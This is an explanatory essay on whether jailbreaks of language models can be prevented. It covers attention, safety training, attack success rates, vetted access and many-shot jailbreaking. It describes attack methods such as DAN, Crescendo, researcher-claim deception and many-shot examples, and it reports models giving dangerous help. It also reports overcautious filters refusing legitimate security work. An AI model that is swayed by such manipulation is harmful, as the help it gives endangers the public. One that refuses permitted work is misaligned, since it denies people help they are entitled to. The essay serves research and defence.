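# Can jailbreaks of language models be prevented, or are they a structural limit of systems that respond to context?

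## What is a jailbreak, and what would count as solving the problem?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer intended it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, take in text and produce more text. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or help making a biological weapon, but people have been finding ways around the refusals for about as long as the products have existed. Researchers disagree about whether better engineering can stop jailbreaks entirely.

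The first well-known jailbreaks followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and were mostly role-play prompts. Kumari's *Explained* describes the most famous, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), as well as Crescendo, a technique Microsoft published in 2024 that approaches a restricted subject through a series of harmless-looking questions. Attackers kept finding new methods. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report from May 2026, says that researchers in Italy got past the controls of 31 systems by writing their requests as poetry. By then the leading developers had begun to add separate filters to their models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a model that went on sale in June 2026 with filters strict enough to block many harmless requests. The company still had to suspend it within days of its release, after a reported jailbreak.

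### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of "I just got a funky phone case!", which comes to nine tokens, with "funky" split in two. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "I just", a good share might go to "got" and some to "took". Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

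P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor. The software usually draws tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

Nearly all current models compute these probabilities with a design called the transformer, whose central mechanism, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), is self-attention. In each layer, each token position i gathers information from itself and the positions before it, as a weighted sum Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j ≤ i. Here vⱼ is a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed at position j, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. The model computes the weights from the tokens of each input, so a phrase near the start of a prompt can change the effect of a phrase thousands of tokens later. This is how the model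 connects a pronoun to its noun, or an instruction to the text it applies to.

A chat product puts formatting on top of this. The developer, or a company that builds on the developer's model, writes a message about how the model should behave. The user types questions, and the product may add documents, web pages and the results of software tools. The serving software joins all of this, called the context, into one sequence, with markers between the parts to show each part's role. The markers are reserved tokens; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them structural delimiters that the model "learns to parse". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream of tokens in which roles are supposed to carry privilege, so that the developer's message outranks the user's, and the model uses a web page as information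 without following instructions in it.

The serving software places the role markers, so the labels are usually correct. Their effect on the answer is less certain, because the model learned how to respond to them in training, and attention crosses a marker as it would any other token.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, which produces a program that continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. A model that has also gone through the second stage, post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

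Post-training begins with example conversations. Lambert notes that the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, though developers now usually apply it only to the assistant's side of the exchange. In an exercise in his book, a small open model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and ends them properly, so the model learns even to take turns. Later comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

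Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. According to The Spokesman-Review, the model typically learns from thousands of requests it should not answer to recognise others like them, and the training is only partly effective. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that a refusal becomes very probable after a prohibited request and a helpful answer very improbable. It does not add a fixed rule like the code that rejects a wrong password on a bank's website.

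*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training at the time mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Just making refusal-like openings more likely in a model without safety training made it about as safe as a model with that training. Newer training may well affect more than the first few tokens, but the probability of a refusal would still depend on the context, and what the model learned in pretraining would still be in the weights.

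### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, and how much a jailbreak opens

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the programmer Willison (2024), who coined the second term, objects. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, reserve prompt injection for cases where an application combines untrusted text with a developer's trusted instructions. Typically, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or developer. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection but is normally the attacker in a jailbreak. The categories overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its refusals by changing its weights, which takes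 no clever input and is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak gets little more than one specific behaviour out of the model, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unlocks a whole class of prohibited requests. Organisations draw the line between the two differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives its lowest score for scope to a technique that works for one action or target, and its highest to one that works across at least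 two unrelated categories of attack. Neither definition requires a universal jailbreak to work on every request.

A jailbreak also doesn't have to produce anything dangerous. Many requests are dual-use, meaning they are legitimate from one person and harmful from another. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words. Anthropic sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It says the jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 only got through requests within that margin or slightly beyond it. The margin also causes false refusals, in which the system blocks legitimate requests.

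### The model and the system around it

Customers usually use a model with other protections around it. A filter is a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activity and can block a response. Anthropic trains its filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not help making Schedule 1 chemicals (chemical-weapons agents and their precursors). Developers also look for patterns of misuse afterward, which may lead them to ban an account, and they set rules about who can use which model. These protections and safety training together make up a system's safeguards.

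When a filter returns the label "harmful", ordinary code blocks the response as reliably as it would reject a wrong password. But the label comes from another trained model, which can be wrong.

The claim that someone has jailbroken a product can therefore mean different things. A prompt that defeats safety training in a laboratory may fail against the deployed system because a filter catches it, and a prompt that gets through the filter may still get the user's account closed. Kumari adds that the harm depends on what the model can access, so a chatbot that produces a forbidden paragraph is a smaller problem than an agent with access to a company's records.

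### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack or a defence as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of prohibited requests, that obtain the prohibited help. Those are different quantities. In the version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, treat as common, a request counts as a success if any one of up to K responses to it passes the judge, so the rate rises with K even when the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

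P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At 1% per try, 100 tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the success rate per try to a tenth means an attacker needs roughly ten times as many tries. That may deter a casual attacker but do little against one with a script and a budget.

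Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. In their main benchmark, the model gave no harmful answers to these plain requests. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at an ordinary setting for randomness, a second language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. With a cruder judge, which only checked whether stock phrases of refusal were missing, the figure was 100%. The choice of judge mattered even more for attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages, which had a success rate of 96.0% with the crude judge and 2.7% with the other. On one model, 31 of 50 supposed answers only translated the request back into English. The researchers had no independent human labels to check either judge against, so the 50% figure is uncertain.

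Real attackers' tries are not independent, either. An attacker who learns from each failure, which researchers call an adaptive attack, does better than the formula predicts. A developer may also close an attacker's account after twenty suspicious requests, which stops the attacker from reaching a hundred tries.

### Three meanings of "solved"

The strictest standard is absolute resistance, which means that no input produces the prohibited help. Under practical resistance, successful inputs may exist, but finding one takes more resources than the attackers in question can or will use. Under managed risk, people do find successful inputs, but these are narrow, and the developer detects and fixes them before they lead to serious harm.

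Whether a locked front door is secure depends on the standard. It doesn't offer absolute resistance, because a locksmith can open it. It offers practical resistance against a passing thief with two minutes and no tools, but not against a professional with the whole evening. Even a mediocre door may meet the standard of managed risk if there is an alarm and the owner replaces the lock as soon as someone tampers with it. Jailbreaks are a worse problem in one way, because picking a lock takes skill every time, whereas a jailbreak is often just text that whoever finds it can post for others to copy.

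The standards also require different evidence. One successful input disproves absolute resistance, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Practical resistance can only be judged against a specified attacker and budget, which is why FAR.AI reports its results in dollars, on the premise that "every frontier AI model has a price to break". The figures estimate the cost to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that a high price does not guarantee that a model is safe. Judging managed risk requires a record over time of how quickly developers learned of jailbreaks and what people did with them in the meantime.

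Developers have largely given up on absolute resistance. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" and aims to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users do. In a December 2025 post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though a quick response could keep reducing the risk. All three standards also require the model to remain useful, though people tend to leave this unsaid. Without that condition, a model could achieve absolute resistance by refusing every request.

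### Two answers

On the engineering view, jailbreaks are known kinds of defect with known remedies. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that already has a defence, and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Developers who invest in layers of protection can make jailbreaks hard enough that most attackers give up.

On the structural view, language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks because they adapt to the instructions, roles and circumstances described in their context, which is also what makes them useful. An attacker only has to describe the right ones. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Ye and colleagues also call the cause of prompt injection structural, because models infer who is speaking more from how a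 text sounds than from its role marker. Their finding is about existing models and leaves open whether a different design could do better.

Both views can be right if the engineers mean practical resistance and their opponents mean absolute resistance. The real dispute is whether developers can make jailbreaks hard enough to find, and keep them that hard to find as attackers learn, without making the model useless to everyone else.

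## Why might a system that relies on context be open to manipulation through context?

The argument that jailbreaks are a structural limit starts from how professionals use context. A pharmacist or a locksmith decides how much to say partly by who is asking and why, and people expect a useful language model to do the same. But a pharmacist can ask for a prescription and phone the doctor who signed it, while a language model usually has only the text in its context.

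### The argument and its premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The right response to many requests depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
2. The model learns who is asking, and why, only from text.
3. An attacker can write any text that an honest user can write.
4. So for some requests, the system must either refuse honest users or help attackers.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, and an attacker can easily fabricate background information. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, likewise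 observe that identical text cannot by itself reveal a difference in intent.

Requests like this are common outside virology. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, pairs each everyday question with a benign scenario and a malicious one. Its topics include checking someone's academic record and protecting trade secrets.

The conclusion follows from how a model produces an answer, because the person at the keyboard appears nowhere in the calculation. If a defender and an attacker send the same prompt x, then for any answer y

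P(y | x, defender) = P(y | x, attacker)

Random sampling may give them different answers, but it won't systematically favour the defender. The same would be true of a human expert who saw only the text, so this part of the argument isn't specific to transformers.

Two of the steps are a little too strong. An honest user can sometimes write text that an attacker can't, such as a password or a code that proves control of a website. But a password helps only if something outside the conversation can check it, because a made-up one looks just as plausible.

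Xu and colleagues point out that, besides helping fully or refusing, a model can also answer an ambiguous request with an explanation that leaves out the dangerous detail. Asked to find flaws in code, it could describe a flaw and suggest a repair without writing a program that exploits it. This works well when honest users and attackers need different things, but less well when a defender needs the exploit to convince a sceptical manager, or when a skilled attacker only needs to know where the flaw is.

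### Ten thousand defenders and ten attackers

Suppose 10,000 people who maintain software and 10 people who want to break into it all send a model the same request to find flaws in a piece of code. Because the text is identical, the model refuses both groups at the same rate. To stop nine of the ten attackers on average, it has to refuse 90% of the requests, including those from about 9,000 maintainers.

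Reading the request more carefully doesn't help tell whether its sender is an attacker or a defender. Before the request is read, the chance that a given sender is an attacker is 10 in 10,010, or about 0.1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how many times likelier an attacker is than a defender to send that text. Here both are equally likely to send it, so the factor is 1 and the chance stays at about 0.1%.

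Refusing at random would do even worse in practice, because attackers can ask again. If each request has a 90% chance of being refused, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. If the system responds consistently, it must either help all ten attackers or refuse all 10,000 defenders.

Now suppose the developer checks identities, and 9,500 defenders and one attacker pass.

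| Policy | Defenders refused | Attackers refused | Defenders refused per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 90% of requests at random | 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everyone who fails the identity check | 500 | 9 | about 56 |
| Refuse everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The check stops the same nine attackers but turns away 500 defenders instead of 9,000. It works because a defender is 9.5 times as likely as an attacker to pass, so passing provides information that the request didn't contain. The one attacker who passes looks exactly like the 9,500 defenders who pass, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. This may not matter much if the request is for help with an ordinary software bug, but one attacker could be too many if the answer would help to build a weapon. The result also depends on how good the check is. If five attackers learned to pass it, the check would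 still turn away 500 defenders but stop only five attackers.

Real systems refuse requests from people doing defensive security work. The filters on Claude Fable 5 block requests to find security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic classes these requests as ambiguous because they may be defensive. When Anthropic retrained a filter in June 2026 to stop a reported bypass, the new version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

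Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, ran into this problem after OpenAI's agents hacked its servers. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the company's Yacine Jernite says that advanced closed models refused to help investigate the hack because they mistook the work for an attempted exploit. Hugging Face instead used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an online survey by Xu and colleagues, 66.3% of 95 respondents said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so the survey can't show how often any particular system makes this mistake.

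### Checking who is asking

With vetted access, the system doesn't rely only on text to learn who is asking. The developer checks the user by some other means, and the result affects what the system will provide.

Wybitul proposes that systems refuse ambiguous requests by default and open categories of knowledge to people who qualify. In pathogen biology, basic facts would stay open to everyone, protocols for gene editing would require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would assign each of the model's answers to a category, and a separate mechanism would check whether the user had the right credential. Existing identity services charge less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude version, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only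 about 0.85% of queries. However, nobody has yet shown that a classifier can sort answers into such categories reliably.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests borrowing the know-your-customer checks that governments require of banks to combat money laundering. Users might also submit a statement of intended use for review, as researchers at many universities do before dual-use experiments. Developers might even have to prohibit VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from.

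Anthropic already runs a simple form of vetted access. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, it gave access only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. A few days later, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

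Vetting can therefore improve the numbers a great deal, as it does for the 10,000 defenders, but it solves only part of the problem. A check can establish who someone is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do with the answer. People lend and steal credentials, and a certified biologist may be the attacker. Vetting also excludes honest people who lack the right credentials. Wybitul concedes that some certificates don't exist in every country, and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

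Vetting the user doesn't prevent prompt injection, either, because an engineer's credentials say nothing about who wrote the web pages that the model reads.

### Deception and override

A system that relies on context can be manipulated through context in two ways. In deception, false context makes a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a burglar might tell a locksmith that he has locked himself out of his own house, and a sensible locksmith could believe him. In override, the harm is plain, but the context changes the model's behaviour anyway. This is like a locksmith who is told that the house belongs to somebody else, but opens it because he likes the burglar.

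One could distinguish deception from override by showing everything in the context to a careful person who knows the developer's rules. The failure is deception if that person would also have helped, and override if they would have refused.

The premises show only that deception is unavoidable. They concern missing information, whereas in a case of override the information is in the text. Honest users seldom make plainly harmful requests, so refusing such requests rarely affects them, and the model doesn't have to choose between refusing honest users and helping attackers. Wybitul similarly separates the problems, calling the usual work on resisting jailbreaks and prompt injections "orthogonal" to the dual-use dilemma. A more intelligent model would still be open to deception, because no amount of intelligence recovers missing information, but it might be much harder to override. Showing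 that override is also unavoidable would take a further argument, about how models compute their answers or about mathematical limits on such systems.

Whether a successful lie counts as a jailbreak depends on which rule the developer intended. If the rule is to help people who say the code is theirs, a model that helps an attacker who says so has followed the rule. If the rule is to help owners and refuse thieves, the model has broken it, but no reader could apply that rule from the text alone. Like the second rule, published policies tend to describe people and purposes that the model can't observe.

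There is some evidence of override in practice. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described a test in February 2026 by a company called Alice, whose experts in chemistry and biology counted an output as a failure only if it was both highly unsafe and usable. In one 54-page conversation, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials, from acquiring them to deploying them. The early requests looked reasonable, but the later ones involved evading the authorities and spreading a weapon, which a careful reader would hardly take for ordinary research. Neither the model nor its filters stopped the conversation. Since this is a single conversation chosen for publication, it shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

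Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran a pilot in which it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to questions about terrorism. Its founder reports in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) that 15% of the responses included a warning about the danger of the request and then supplied the content anyway. A model can therefore identify a harm and help regardless, which a lack of information can't explain. But the pilot doesn't show that something in the context caused the models to help, because it used single questions with no jailbreak and the 15% pools all the ways in which the organisation worded them.

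### The Tech Against Terrorism test

In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism deliberately varied one part of the context by writing each request in three forms, with a stated harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim that the user was a researcher. Compliance rose from 17% with the harmful purpose to 42% with the research claim, although the technical content was the same. Hadley explains the rise by a conflict between two objectives that models learn in training, to be useful to real researchers and to refuse malicious users. The questions were all in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse (Tech Against Terrorism, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026).

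A larger edition followed in October 2026. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, using 627 questions a terrorist would need answered before an attack. The National reports that users who said they were terrorists intending to commit an atrocity got a usable response in just under 2% of cases. Users who said they were safety researchers got one in 16.9% of cases, or 8.9 times as often. Hadley told the press that a model which behaves like this has been made polite rather than safe.

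He is right that the lower figure offers little comfort. An attacker doesn't have to announce a plan for mass murder, so the rate for supposed researchers is a better guide to what a sensible attacker could obtain. Refusing self-declared terrorists is still worth doing, because it stops careless attackers and affects almost no honest users. Even with the research claim, about 83% of requests produced no usable response.

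Whether the models were wrong to take the claim into account depends on the question. Entrevue's *Terrorism* says that the test covered weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and terrorist financing. A genuine researcher may well need to know how extremist groups raise money, though a liar could get the same answer through deception. But being a safety researcher doesn't justify getting working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon from a public chatbot, so a model that would otherwise refuse to give them should still refuse when a user makes the claim. The 16.9% figure combines both kinds of case, so it can't show how much of the gap better training could close without making models refuse genuine researchers.

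Of the 134 models tested, 81 gave at least one complete answer, 51 others gave useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally. According to CBS News, a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100 on a severity-weighted measure of how consistently it refused. Because one complete answer was enough to fail, the number of failures depends partly on how many questions the testers asked.

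Press accounts differ on what the 2% covers. The National presents it as the result for the whole survey, while Entrevue attributes it to the best-known commercial models. The test also included 13 models whose weights someone had altered to remove refusals, and two such models in the pilot had complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the 13 were among the 134 and behaved similarly, they alone would raise the average to nearly 9%, so the 2% probably describes a smaller group of models.

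The benchmark measures what a model provides, not whether a person could act on it. CBS News reports that the organisation found no evidence of terrorists using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The report's compliance figures are evidence of how models respond to a stated purpose, but only indirect evidence of danger.

### Refusing some things to everyone

Tech Against Terrorism complains that models respond to "the stated purpose of the request, rather than the request itself". This complaint reflects a serious objection to the structural argument. Deception works by supplying a context in which answering would be right. If nobody should get instructions for a nerve agent from a public chatbot, no such context exists, and it makes no difference who is asking or why.

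This objection succeeds for the requests it covers. It also shows that a system can respond to context without doing so on every subject. A bank clerk can adapt to each customer, but charming the clerk won't open a vault that is on a time lock. Similarly, the premises don't rule out a language model that adapts to context on most subjects but gives fixed responses on a few.

It is hard to decide what belongs in the fixed region, where a model refuses in every context. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), for example, argues that soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model "must not refuse" their legitimate questions. The researchers built three sets of military questions to measure refusals and tested 31 public models. Developers could keep the refusals in the public product and give the armed forces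 a different model, but that brings back the problems of vetted access, and the refusals would then apply only in contexts open to the public.

Ordinary users don't agree on the boundary either. Xu and colleagues asked 95 respondents about seven requests, each with a harmless reason attached. For a question about how scammers obtain personal information, 56.9% leaned towards an answer and 14.7% towards refusal. For one about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% leaned towards an answer, 34.7% towards refusal, and the rest were neutral or unsure. For one about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 66.3% leaned towards refusal and 12.6% towards an answer. The survey asked only whether the model should respond, but the level of detail also matters. Most people would accept a general account of what happened in the laboratory but object to a list of quantities.

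The boundary therefore has to depend on detail as well as topic, and a developer has to decide how much detail is too much for each subject. Restricting more detail means refusing more honest users, but restricting less leaves useful pieces available to attackers, who can sometimes split a harmful task into innocent parts. Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs.

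A model or filter must also recognise when an answer falls inside the region. This is harder than reading a clock, as a time lock does, because a weapon recipe can appear in any wording, language or code. An attacker can leave the rule alone and try to disguise the recipe. Disguising a recipe differs from lying about one's purpose because a usable recipe must contain the dangerous information in some form, and a good enough reader could find it. Developers therefore have a reason to judge the answer as well as the request.

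For a small set of extremely dangerous outputs, a developer can avoid the dilemma by having the model refuse everyone, accepting that the few people with a good reason to ask will be refused too. The premises don't imply that such a refusal must fail. But it will hold only if nothing else in the context can override it, and a language model produces the refusal using the same weights and the same stream of tokens as it uses for every other answer.

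## How does text in the prompt override safety training inside a transformer?

When a model gives plainly harmful help, it already has the information it would need to refuse, so the explanation must lie in how it turns text into an answer. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the source of each affects how hard it would be to remove. A new architecture might fix a weakness of the transformer, and better training might fix a weakness of safety training. A weakness that comes from the model's ability to learn from context would be harder to remove, because much of the model's usefulness depends on that ability.

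### One channel for rules and attacks

A transformer has no separate place for rules. It processes the developer's message and the attacker's text with the same attention calculation and the same weights, so the rest of the context can weaken a safety instruction's effect on the output. *Token Democracy* (Young, 2025) sums up this design as "one token, one vote". Young concludes that safety training can make harmful answers less probable but not impossible.

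Young is right about the shared channel, but texts can share a channel without having equal influence. In attention, the model gives each token a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose a token in the safety instruction scores 5 points higher than each token in a user's message. Against a single user token, the instruction token gets 99.3% of the attention weight. Against 148 user tokens it gets about half, and against 10,000 it gets 1.5%, so an attacker could reduce the instruction's influence by writing a long message. If training widened the gap to 20 points, the instruction token would keep about 98% of the weight even against ten million user tokens.

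A real model has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so a single weight only roughly indicates how much a word influences the output. The bigger problem for the developer is that the model computes attention scores from text the attacker chooses. Words that resemble an instruction may also get a high score.

Young also claims, more formally, that for any safety instruction and any unwanted behaviour, some adversarial input makes that behaviour more likely than the safety instruction followed by a harmless question would. This is weaker than it sounds, because the adversarial input appears in the formula without the safety instruction, whereas a real attacker can't delete the developer's message. Young argues from the fact that transformers can approximate almost any function from one text to another. Those functions include ones that refuse a given request whatever surrounds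 it, so the argument doesn't show what a particular trained model will do. Young acknowledges that this is not a formal proof, and that the outcome depends on how the model learns to weight the competing texts.

Young compares jailbreaks with the patterned glasses that fool face-recognition systems. Those systems used convolutional networks rather than transformers, so if the comparison holds, the weakness isn't specific to attention. Any system that reads rules and untrusted text in one sequence has to learn to tell them apart, and how well it learns depends on its training. Some researchers propose designs that mark or separate instructions, which would change how the text reaches the model.

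### Examples as evidence

In-context learning is when a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its context, without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and then gives another English word, the model will usually supply the French.

Many researchers understand this as inference. During pretraining the model met many kinds of document, and each example in the prompt makes some kinds more probable than others as the source of the text. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the idea to jailbreaks of models that read both images and text. They treat a model as having two modes, one safe and one harmful. After the model reads examples d₁ … dₖ, Bayes' rule gives

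odds(harmful, given the examples) = odds(harmful) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here rᵢ is the probability of example dᵢ in the harmful mode divided by its probability in the safe mode, both given the examples before it. Safety training lowers the starting odds of the harmful mode, and examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests raise the odds again.

Suppose safety training sets the starting odds of the harmful mode over the safe one at one in a million, and each harmful example in the prompt doubles them. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them to about one in a thousand. Twenty multiply them by about a million, making the two modes equally likely. If more safety training cut the starting odds to one in a billion, about thirty examples would make the modes equally likely.

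| Harmful examples in the context | Probability of harmful mode, starting at 1 in a million | Probability of harmful mode, starting at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

In a test without examples, the extra training would look like a thousandfold improvement, but an attacker could undo it by adding ten more examples to the prompt. Training that changed the ratios would help much more. If the model learned that compliant answers in the prompt don't indicate how it should answer, each ratio would be 1, and adding examples would not change the odds.

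Real examples overlap, so the tenth usually adds less than the first. Zhang and colleagues subtract a term for this redundancy. To check whether two modes are a reasonable simplification, they recorded the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different sets of examples. Two clusters fitted the activity better than one, three or four, after a penalty for complexity. But the researchers had varied the prompts, so the clusters may partly reflect different kinds of prompt. The test also doesn't show that the model calculates odds internally. One of the impossibility theorems about jailbreaks also treats a model as a mixture of behaviours, but adds further assumptions.

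### How success grows with the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256, on tasks ranging from insulting users to producing violent and deceitful content. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models they compared adopt the harmful behaviour. The basic attack needed API access, because the ordinary chat products didn't let users insert invented conversations.

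The researchers found that success followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when a harmful answer is very improbable and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets how improbable the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly added examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that the left side can't fall below, however many examples the attacker adds. The power law describes this logarithm, so the attack success rate doesn't follow a power law.

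Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but it did not reduce α. If K were zero and α were 0.5, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples. That is an obstacle when context is short, but a smaller one when a prompt can hold several novels. Training the models specifically on this attack also failed to prevent it when the prompt was long enough. The models were from 2023, so the results don't show how well the attack works today.

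Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar result with a different method. They fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They interpreted the results to mean that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to relearn it from examples in the prompt.

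They also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on just one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed which source the models expected. Enough fine-tuning suppressed learning of the other four, though larger models needed more. So training can change more than the starting odds, at least in a toy setting where suppressing the unwanted behaviour doesn't interfere with anything else the developer wants.

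Neither formula proves that models perform Bayesian inference. On the artificial text, Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula, the power law and two other formulas all fitted the full data about equally well. The Bayesian formula predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5% better than the others did, which is some evidence in its favour.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The strongest reason to blame in-context learning in general is that Anil and colleagues saw the same kind of power law on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer of them before giving harmful answers. The odds formula has no term for attention, so a different architecture that learned from examples as readily could have the same weakness.

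But the two kinds of learning could follow similar curves without depending on exactly the same parts of the model. Anil and colleagues say only that if both do depend on the same parts, it may be hard to stop the attack without damaging useful learning. A model might in principle learn translation from examples and still ignore examples of how to answer questions about weapons.

Repeating a request follows different scaling laws from adding examples. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied how attack success grows with the number of answers sampled. Without attack text, a model refuses some requests almost every time, so the share of requests that have never succeeded falls slowly, as a power law. Strong attack text can give even the best-defended request a real chance of succeeding on each try. In one test on a small Llama model,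 that chance was around 10%, so the probability of fifty tries all failing would be only 0.5%. Repeated tries can therefore be much more effective when the attacker also changes the context.

### Countering examples with a refusal

If a model treats harmful examples in the prompt as evidence of how to respond, a developer can counter them with an example of a refusal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding one fixed example after the user's request. This requires no retraining, and the attacker can't write anything after the example.

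Researchers gave two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. They plotted each model's internal activity on a map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activity lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and at sixteen it lay among the harmless prompts. This suggests that the examples change how the model represents the request, as well as how it responds.

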